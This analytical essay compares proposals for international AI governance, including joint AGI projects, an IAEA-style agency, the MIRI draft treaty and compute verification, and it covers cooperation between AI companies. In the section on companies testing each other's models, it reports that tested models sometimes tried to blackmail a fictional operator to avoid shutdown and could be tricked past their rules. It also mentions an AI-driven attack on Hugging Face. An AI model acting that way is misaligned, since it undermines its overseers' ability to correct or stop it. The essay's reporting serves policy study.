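MacAskill's proposed project would have nine founding countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries could buy shares and become members.

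Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP would need the project's permission and checks that the model will not learn to automate much of AI research. A country that stayed out could remain "in good standing" by respecting the limit and not attacking members. It would receive a small share of the profits, cheap but restricted use of the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all trade in AI.

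The project MacAskill proposes would hire one or more existing companies to do the work, so most of the staff would come from companies like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The project would own the resulting models. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The founders would hold the model weights in encrypted parts, which they could combine only if six of the nine founders agreed. Secret sharing makes this possible by splitting a key into nine pieces, so that any six are enough to rebuild it but five give no information about it. The protection would be weaker while a model was running, because computers normally need the decrypted weights to run it.

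Founders would pay roughly in proportion to their shares. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he wants the project to fund runs three or ten times larger than companies would fund. Even at $1 trillion, the American share would exceed $500 billion.

MacAskill argues that the United States would have reason to accept partners even though it could build AGI without them, because they would share the cost, supply researchers and put American orders for chips first. If persuasion failed, the partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China or start a rival project. He admits that such threats seem unlikely now but thinks they would become more plausible if leaders believed that AGI was close. However, that is also when the United States would have the most to lose by sharing control.

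He calls the plan "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He has also become less sure that such a project is desirable, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. His other worries include bureaucracy and the danger of concentrating so much power in one project.

### Who could pass or block a decision

MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. He reserves 10% for countries in good standing and puts the remaining 23% up for sale to other governments, companies and individuals. Only countries may vote, in proportion to their shares. Most decisions need a simple majority, but major decisions need two-thirds. These include which company to hire, when to deploy a model and which limits to put on its values.

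The number of voting shares depends on who buys the 23%. If governments buy all of it, every share carries a vote, but if companies and individuals buy all of it, only the other 77% of shares do.

| Who votes in favour | Governments buy the 23% | Companies and individuals buy it |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 67.5% |
| United States and holders of the reserved 10% | 62% | 80.5% |
| United States and the other eight founders | 67% | 87% |
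| United States and buyers of the 23% | 75% | (buyers have no votes) |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 32.5% |

The United States wins every ordinary vote by itself in both cases. When every share votes, it needs at least 14.7 more percentage points to reach the two-thirds required for a major decision. The other founders have 15, so all nine founders together exceed two-thirds by only a third of a point. If neither the buyers nor the countries with the reserved 10% helped, any founder with more than a third of a point could block the decision. The buyers could supply the missing votes without the other founders. The countries with the reserved 10% could not, but they could make up for the loss of a founder with up to about 10 points. If each group votes as a block, the reserved votes never change the result.

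Blocking a major decision takes more than a third of the votes. The United States has that many alone, so no coalition can pass a major decision it opposes. The other founders and the buyers can also block one together, with 38%, but the buyers and the holders of the reserved shares fall just short, with 33%.

The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how often a voter could turn a winning coalition into a losing one by leaving it. In the first case, six coalitions of the four blocks can win a major vote. The United States is indispensable in all six, the other founders in two and the buyers in two. That gives the United States six of the ten indispensable positions, or 60% of the power over major decisions. It has all of the power over ordinary ones.

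In the second case, the United States can also take major decisions alone, because 52 is more than two-thirds of 77. The shares would go on sale in stages, so if unsold shares do not count, the United States could decide alone at the start, when the members choose the company to hire. To prevent this, governments would have to buy more than one of the 23 points. The reserved shares might have no votes either, because the draft treaty lists influence as a benefit for members only. Governments would then have to buy more than 11 points.

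MacAskill's main text avoids this problem by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would then need the support of five of the other eight, any four founders could block a decision, and New Zealand's vote would count as much as Japan's. But the draft treaty leaves out this rule, the kill switches and the division of the weights. Countries that signed it as written would be accepting an American majority without the three strongest checks on it.

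### What happened to earlier joint projects

The original Intelsat had a sturdier voting rule, and a similar one would repair MacAskill's draft treaty. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points, so the United States always needed some allies' support, however large its own share became. After 60 days of deadlock, some decisions, including budgets and launches, needed only 8.5 points beyond the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

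Intelsat is the most encouraging precedent for a joint project. The United States had a clear lead in communications satellites and could have built the network alone. It chose to share the network, largely to win friends in the Cold War and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. In August 1962, Congress created a company, COMSAT, to manage the American side. The partners signed interim agreements two years later, launched a satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. COMSAT hired other companies to build the technology, as the joint project MacAskill proposes would hire an AI developer.

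The United States gained early control of Intelsat by promising to renegotiate that control later. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, COMSAT began to hand over management, and the American vote could not exceed 40%. Regional satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. The United States also had less reason to support Intelsat after the Cold War, and it became a private company in 2001.

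The renegotiation is where the analogy worries me-too optimists least and should worry them most.

All the negotiators in 1964 expected Europe's satellite technology to catch up, so the Europeans could expect to bargain from a stronger position later. MacAskill's interim arrangement would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. If AGI arrived before 2040, the permanent terms could be discussed after the project had built it, when the country that controlled it might have no reason to make concessions.

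An AGI project would also differ from Intelsat in how much sensitive technology it had to share. Armed forces had their own satellites, so Intelsat never had to share the most sensitive systems, and American secrecy rules still kept some technical information from it. The same AGI would be useful for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons research. The American government also controlled every rocket available to Intelsat in the 1960s, whereas companies own most of today's AI chips. Forethought argues that AGI's enormous commercial value would make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a lot. But that value would also raise the reward for breaking the agreement, as a larger prize does in the two-company example.

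CERN avoided most of these problems because it studies particle physics, where countries lose little by sharing results with rivals. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. A frontier AI laboratory would have to hide its most valuable results, perhaps even from some of its members. It would also need new funding much more often than CERN, because AI chips last about four years. CERN is a good model for shared computing or openly published safety research, but a poor one for building AGI.

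ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows that rivals can build something together. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the machine in about ten years. In 2024 the managers moved the start of research to 2034. Members pay largely by making components at home, which spreads the expertise but means that parts from several continents have to fit together. Hausenloy and colleagues cite ITER as a facility that no single country could copy, but several companies already build frontier AI. A delay of this length would make a CERN for AI irrelevant. It would do less harm to MAGIC, which would bar everyone else from building advanced AI and put safety before speed.

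The closest precedent for MAGIC is the Baruch Plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first and refused to surrender its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

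The Baruch Plan failed in large part because of the order of its steps. Moscow would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had the only bombs, under an authority in which it expected to be outvoted. Intelsat for AGI makes a similar request of China. In other respects, AI may be easier to control than nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could mine its own uranium, but the most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers in countries friendly to the United States. Both governments might also fear losing control of their own AI, whereas a bomb does nothing until someone uses it. However, an AI model can be copied onto a hard drive, which makes it harder to contain than a reactor.

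### Slowness, theft and China

Two years from an American law to a signed agreement was quick for diplomacy, but it is a long time in AI. To move faster, MacAskill proposes negotiating with a few allies, leaving the hardest questions for later and hiring a company that already knows how to build the models, which makes a fast start plausible. This approach would not help MAGIC, which has to build a new institution and persuade nearly everyone to join. MacAskill's project can act fast on ordinary matters because the United States decides them alone, so each check that makes it more international would slow it down.

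More countries also mean more people and buildings from which a spy could steal model weights. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as a reassuring precedent, because the American military kept it secret from the public although about 130,000 people worked on it. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its designs to the Soviet Union. MacAskill limits the founders mainly to countries used to sharing secrets, and dividing the weights would stop any single founder from taking them. Companies are vulnerable too. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights. A joint project would probably be safer than today's companies and less safe than a single government's laboratory.

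China would be harder to include. A project limited to American allies might turn a race between companies into a race between blocs. MacAskill would invite China to buy shares, offer it benefits even if it stayed out, and cut it off from AI trade if it kept training frontier models. Even if China bought the entire 23%, it would own only about 24% with its part of the reserved shares, well short of the third it would need to block a major decision. It would have stopped its own frontier work in exchange for dividends and a promise. A Chinese government that feared American dominance would have little reason to agree, unless it feared uncontrolled AI more or thought it was losing the race anyway. MAGIC treats China as a possible leader from the start, which is fairer and more likely to stop the race, but it would require more trust than the American and Chinese governments have shown.

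### Whether companies would join

A company with a successful frontier business has obvious reasons to refuse to join an international project. MacAskill would offer it a contract, much larger training runs and the chance to buy shares. It would also have a reason to join because of the ban on training frontier models outside the project. The company that wins the contract might benefit overall. Under the draft treaty, companies that don't win it would get no compensation, only the right to buy non-voting shares. They and many of their investors would lobby hard against the treaty. Some writers would rather leave development inside companies and open ownership of those companies to investors around the world.

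Governments could also compel companies by law. The American Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a government could use these powers to take up so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without Congress or the courts. These powers would also work only on American soil, and no law can make reluctant researchers do good work. MacAskill thinks some researchers would be more willing to join an international project than a purely American one, which is plausible but untested.

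### Whether the project would speed AI up

MacAskill concedes that his project would bring AGI sooner. He accepts this because a large lead would let the builders stop at the moments that matter most. He expects AI systems that can do research to do most of the safety work once they exist, so he values an extra month after that point more than one now. He thinks people could control such systems while they were only about as capable as humans.

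The argument has some support in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader with rivals far behind has less reason to neglect safety. But it depends on the lead being real and on the project using it to slow down. If China stayed out and copied or stole the results, the larger training runs would speed up both sides. A government that had spent half a trillion dollars would also face pressure to produce results. MAGIC runs less of this risk because it would start with existing capabilities and wait for proof of safety, but it would need a nearly worldwide ban.

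The safety of a joint project depends heavily on who can order it to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse designed safeguards for a project run by the American government alone, but an international project could use them too. Under her proposal, Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse a new training run. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and the team would have to show that its work was safe before each new stage. Staff would report worrying AI abilities well before those abilities reached the level that required a pause. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system for rushing intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

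MacAskill's draft treaty is less specific on this point. It leaves starting or stopping a training run to a scaling policy that members would adopt by a two-thirds vote, rather than listing it among the major decisions. If companies and individuals had bought the 23%, the United States could adopt that policy by itself.

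## International bodies to oversee companies that build AI

Governments could let companies build AI and agree only on its limits. They would not need a joint laboratory, a shared budget for chips or a formula for sharing profits, but they would still need a way to detect violations.

Making and enforcing an international rule takes five steps. Governments agree on the rule, and each declares what it has that the rule covers. Inspectors compare the declarations with the facts. If the two don't match, some authority has to decide whether a party broke the rule, and if one did, someone has to impose a sanction.

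### The nuclear model

Most proposals borrow these steps from the control of nuclear weapons. The rule comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to pass theirs on. The IAEA checks compliance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that it monitors more than 700 declared sites and has about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The agency's board can report violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

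North Korea went through all five steps. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 it declared its plutonium and let inspectors in. Within about a year, they found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 it refused a special inspection, and within weeks the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council. The Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, about 13 years later, after North Korea had left the treaty and tested a bomb.

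Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes AI versions of the IAEA and the NPT. The plan starts with national rules that would require a company to notify its own government before a very large training run, currently one above 10²⁶ FLOP. Later, the rules would also require a risk assessment, and eventually they might require approval. An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and check that countries and companies follow them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology by helping members with research and access, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

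The agency would start by checking whether companies have published the safety policies they promised, which is very easy to do. It would then check data centres remotely. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing. Inspectors would visit in person only later, mainly to check that nobody has tampered with the chips.

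Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, his counterpart to the NPT, countries without a certified system of AI regulation could not import the most advanced chips. This sanction suits the chip supply chain better than the nuclear one because the chip supply chain has fewer suppliers. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of countries that export nuclear technology, has between 6 and 59. The ban would hurt most countries badly, but it would do little to the United States, whose companies design the chips, and less each year to China, which is building its own supply chain.

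### Certifying countries instead of companies

An international body could also oversee companies indirectly, by examining the governments that regulate them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose rules for AI meet agreed minimum standards. The proposal is based on the international bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts to stop money laundering. "Civilian" here means all AI except what a state builds for sensitive purposes such as war and espionage.

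The proposal relies on trade restrictions for enforcement, as Ho and colleagues suggested for their governance organization. The import ban would cover any goods whose supply chains include AI, and certified countries could also stop selling specialised chips to uncertified ones. In the strictest version, a country must write these bans into law before it can get a certificate. Governments usually hesitate to impose sanctions that hurt their own importers, but under this rule a government that hesitated would lose access to the other members' markets. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests that a few major countries could begin and that others would join to protect their trade.

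This would probably work on a medium-sized exporter, but it would be much harder to apply to the countries that matter most for frontier AI. If the United States or China stayed out, the members would have to cut off one of their biggest trading partners. The ban would also be difficult to enforce at the border, because a customs officer can't tell from a car whether its designers used an uncertified model. As more companies use AI for routine work, the ban would come to cover almost everything.

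Certification also relies on the honesty of national regulators. A government that secretly helped its own company break the rules could keep its certificate until another country noticed. Belfield's agency would inspect companies and data centres directly, which would make such cheating harder, but governments would have to admit more foreign inspectors. He sees the two approaches as points on a spectrum, and a certifying body could later start inspecting companies.

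### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a much stricter regime than Belfield, whose proposed agency would help companies build frontier AI safely. The MIRI draft would stop companies from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to control it. The three proposals specify the five steps as follows.

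| | AI agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | Certified countries (*International Governance of Civilian AI*) | MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Safety standards for the largest training runs | Minimum standards for national regulation | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and none above 10²² without approval |
| **Declaration** | Companies report large runs and data centres | Countries submit their rules for review | Countries register every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips or the equivalent |
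| **Inspection** | Remote checks, later visits | Review of national regulators | Permanent monitoring of data centres, plus visits at 24 hours' notice |
| **Finding** | By the agency | By the certifying body | By the United States and China, unanimously |
| **Sanction** | No advanced chips | No trade in AI goods, possibly no chips | Economic sanctions, then sabotage or military force |

The MIRI draft's upper limit on training compute is the same as Miotti's for MAGIC. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it by mid-2025. Under the draft, people could keep using these models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it.

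For training runs between the two thresholds, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the data centre, check that the code uses only methods from an approved list, and approve the run in writing. A start-up in Ohio that wanted to train a mid-sized chatbot would therefore need the Chinese inspector's signature. The treaty's technical staff could exempt fields they consider safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

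Under the MIRI draft treaty, an Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. This reflects who has the power, but it leaves a serious gap. Surprise inspections and findings that someone has broken the treaty both need the council's consent, so either government could block an inspection of its own data centres or a ruling against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models its surprise inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council vote to stop it. Barring the accused government from voting would close the gap, provided the United States and China would sign a treaty with that rule.

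Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting the two governments rely on their own spies and satellites. The technical staff would also pass everything they learned to both governments. Either government could then conclude that the other was cheating, even if the council could never say so.

The sanctions would also work differently for large and small countries. If trade restrictions and visa bans failed, any member with credible evidence of a violation could sabotage the violator's AI programme, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would risk nuclear war. If one of those two cheated, the other's realistic sanction would be to leave the treaty, as the United States left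 its treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and first hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A superpower leaving in order to race would be unlikely to do this. The commentary on the draft acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build and mentions a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

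Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up America's lead, might expose secrets, would cost industry a lot and has no political support now. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that careful companies could manage it, has good reason to prefer Belfield's agency.

### What inspectors could check

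Verification is possible only because large AI projects need thousands of expensive chips. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to find its chip clusters, move them into declared buildings and submit a register. The owners could keep their chips. Inspectors would compare the register with sales records, electricity use, satellite images and reports from whistleblowers.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because only a few companies can produce them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Taiwan's disputed status need not prevent this. The IAEA already inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites under an arrangement with the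 United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could allow only slow cables in data centres meant to run existing models. They could also measure power use, or repeat a sample of the declared computations to see whether the results match. Chips that report on their own use would make much of this unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop versions that can withstand tampering by a government. Until then, they propose keeping inspectors permanently on site and switching off any chips that nobody can check.

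How much a cheat could achieve depends on how many chips he can hide. The table below uses the draft's assumption that an H100 runs at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic. The chances of discovery also come from Scher and colleagues.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Chance of discovery | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No declaration needed | 2 years | 200 years |
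| 100 | Probably low | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably high | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | High | 3 hours | 12 days |

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP looks enforceable with present methods. A violator would need about 10,000 chips to exceed it within a few months, and intelligence agencies could probably find that many. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times stricter, and 1,000 hidden chips could exceed it in less than two weeks. The stricter limit would be safer but harder to enforce, so governments that want an agreement soon might do better to start with the looser one and tighten it as inspections improve.

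### What they would probably miss

The numbers in the table get worse every year because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and the 1,000 hidden chips could train it in two weeks instead of three years. Some improvements arrive all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have been worth about two years of ordinary progress.

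This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research. Members could not fund, publish or teach work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This restriction would be the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to enforce, since a new algorithm needs no special building and fits on a memory stick. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, outside auditors in some organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so governments could plausibly track the most important people. But Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

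Small training runs are another weak point. A developer trying to cheat could spread 1,000 chips over 63 rooms, with no more than 16 in each, and train a single model across all of them. The draft forbids this and research into how to do it well, but the rooms would be harder to find than a single warehouse.

The use of AI inside companies may be the most serious gap. Inspectors can see that a data centre is running models without knowing whether the models are serving customers or designing new models. Scher and colleagues thought this gap acceptable in August 2025, because existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Eleven months later, employees of the frontier companies were warning that AI might soon automate AI research. The July attack on Hugging Face also came from models that OpenAI was running, so a limit on new training would not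 have stopped it. A regime designed today would need rules for internal use, and nobody yet knows how well outsiders could enforce them.

Military computers pose a separate problem. The MIRI draft allows inspectors less access to sensitive sites, and the certification scheme excludes military AI. The EU's AI Act exempts systems meant only for military or national-security use, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that similar exemptions recur across the countries it studied. Governments often keep their rules for such systems secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any exist. An agreement that limited only commercial AI would leave governments an obvious way to cheat, which is to do the restricted work on military computers.

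### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

People criticised the idea of an IAEA for AI as soon as politicians and company leaders took it up in 2023. Belfield answers three of the criticisms.

The first critics argued that governments agreed about the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA in 1957, but have no such agreement about AI. Belfield replied in 2024 that the leading states already agreed that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that government tests of new models would show how serious the threat was. Events in the two years since then support the critics more than Belfield. The attack on Hugging Face was more vivid evidence of the danger than most tests could provide, but four months later Trump still rejected any "globalist regulation". He objects to the international body itself, so more evidence of danger may not change his position.

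Other critics say that uranium is physical and software is not. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for training one. He calculates that by 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. That is a good answer for training, but inspectors can control little once someone has copied the finished model. Belfield also says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

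The remaining criticism is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that by most assessments it has been remarkably successful, and Scher and colleagues agree that the NPT has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining the treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. How well the nuclear model has to work for AI depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. Four failures in half a century would be a fine record for an agency meant to get companies to follow good safety practice, but a disaster for a treaty against superintelligence if a single failure could kill everybody.

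A stronger objection than these is that the NPT imposes inspections mainly on countries without nuclear weapons and let the five recognised powers keep theirs, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind the two countries that lead in AI. The closer precedents are the treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles, such as START in 1991. Each side let in the other's inspectors, shared data from its missile tests and promised not to hide anything from the other's satellites. Those treaties had no strong central agency. The MIRI draft follows this pattern more than its many references to the IAEA suggest. The pattern is probably the right one for Washington and Beijing, though an agency like the IAEA would be more useful for everyone else.

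Governments also dislike giving an outside body power over anything that affects their security. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) anticipated this reluctance but still concluded that an international AI organisation would work best with binding powers. It suggested starting with a forum for debate that could acquire more authority later. The IAEA's powers grew in a similar way, from early inspection rules that covered only research reactors and small power plants. Belfield thinks that building his institutions may take years or decades, a realistic timeline for diplomacy that would still alarm anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

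### What exists in December 2026

So far, the European Union is the only international body that can order AI companies to do anything, and it enforces its AI Act only in its own market. Several other bodies can study, test or discuss AI.

The UN General Assembly created two international bodies on AI in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence for governments, but they may not tell governments what to do and can't demand information from companies. The panel's preliminary report came out in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue, a two-day meeting in Geneva. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the report as presenting evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic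 institutions. These concerns are broader than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's worry about losing control of AI.

The Dialogue has no power to adopt binding rules either. Its main strength is its membership. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* quotes Guterres as saying that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion of AI governance before. Most of them have no frontier developer to regulate, but under a certification scheme they could close their markets to those without certification.

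The national AI safety institutes have the most technical expertise. Ten countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, agreed with the EU in Seoul in 2024 to link their institutes in a network. China is not a member. The institutes test new models and compare methods. The British and American institutes, which have since dropped "safety" from their names, agreed to test at least one model together and consider exchanging staff. Belfield hoped that the institutes' shared methods would grow into the first international standards, which may still happen. But the network can't force a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and most of the institutes depend on companies' cooperation. The European AI Office is an exception because it can demand information under the AI Act and fine companies that break it.

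The US–China dialogue includes the two governments that matter most. Axios reported in September that they had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. VOA later reported that the two leaders had agreed on human control of military AI. These agreements don't limit what companies may build or let either country inspect the other, but they resemble the early stages of the path that Scher and colleagues lay out. That path starts with joint declarations and secure communication, moves on to advance notice of large training runs, and ends with limits and inspections. Advance notice would be a sensible next request. It would place little burden on either country, and each could check some of the other's notices against its own intelligence.

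The newest initiative came from the Bridgetown summit on AI safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November. According to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight. Speaking to reporters at the close, he asked governments only to "begin discussions", dpa-AFX reports. The framework would include common safety measures and tests, minimum standards of transparency, independent evaluation of frontier models and help for countries that can't test models themselves. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* adds that serious incidents would have to be reported across borders.

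This would cover parts of the rule, the declaration and the inspection. The published outline does not specify who would decide that a company or country had broken the rules, or what would happen next. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reports that Guterres also said he did not want one model for everybody. He wants national systems that can work together, with comparable tests and a common vocabulary. This approach makes the framework easier to sign and leaves enforcement to each government.

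Poor countries would need a lot of help to use it. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents and poor countries have six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres has proposed a fund for testing and training, with a first target of about $3 billion, but the summit's declaration named no donors.

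Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, suggested a way for small countries to act without waiting for the UN. She wants purchases of foreign models to be conditional on the right to cut them off in an emergency, and she thinks a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados. With fewer than 300,000 people, Barbados is too small a market to dictate terms to OpenAI, but many small countries might be able to if they made the same demand together. The certification scheme relies on the same kind of pressure.

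The summit's declaration is a non-binding political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had promised to support it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have eleven months left to get the framework agreed. UN diplomacy seldom moves that fast. Shortly before the summit, for example, governments extended their long-running talks on autonomous weapons until 2028.

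## How AI companies could govern development together

The few companies that train frontier AI could agree among themselves to limit what they build, without a treaty, and they have already tried the easier kinds of cooperation. Telling a rival about a security flaw does a company almost no harm. Letting outsiders read its internal files is harder to accept, and a company that agrees to a limit on how capable its models may become could lose the market.

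### Sharing research and warnings

AI companies share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. Members benefit because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's.

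But members decide what to report, and they can warn one another without telling governments or the public. Neither Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, nor any Chinese developer was a member at the time of the agreement.

In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI proposed that frontier developers agree on safety principles, share what they learn about new risks and find ways to reduce the race between them. One of its examples was a common standard for control evaluations, which test whether people could stop a misbehaving model from doing harm. OpenAI compared such standards to building codes and fire standards. Experts wrote many of those codes and standards, but they work largely because cities and states made them law and send inspectors.

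### Testing each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results in August.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override those instructions, but they were somewhat easier to trick into breaking their rules than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. They refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, while the OpenAI models refused much less often and made more mistakes.

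Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users who wanted to make drugs or biological weapons. Every model Anthropic studied, including its own, sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down.

Both companies therefore published unflattering facts about their own products, which is encouraging. But the tests covered only models already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a release. A year later, an unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The exchange also depended on goodwill. That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, though it promised to keep access open for safety tests.

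### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a sequence of steps that starts with one company acting alone and ends with the whole world taking part. Holland & Knight describes the steps in detail.

The first step is to put independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the same access as an employee to its systems, training and safety work. They would report incidents as they happen, form their own view of how the models behave, and check whether staff follow the safety rules. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. A company can do this without asking its competitors, and Anthropic promised to do so.

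In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. They might set checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software at more than a certain rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before releasing it or training it further. They could also limit the amount of compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI systems to improve AI. Amodei admits that some of this would need government help, possibly including antitrust waivers.

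The third step would extend coordination to undemocratic countries, with inspections to check compliance. It would need many of the mechanisms in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Holland & Knight calls it the most distant and speculative of the three steps.

The order makes sense, because evaluators could supply the evidence that a pact between companies would need. OpenAI can't see whether Anthropic is using AI to redesign its own models, and Anthropic would not want OpenAI to look. Evaluators with access to both companies could tell each whether the other was keeping to a limit, without revealing how either company works.

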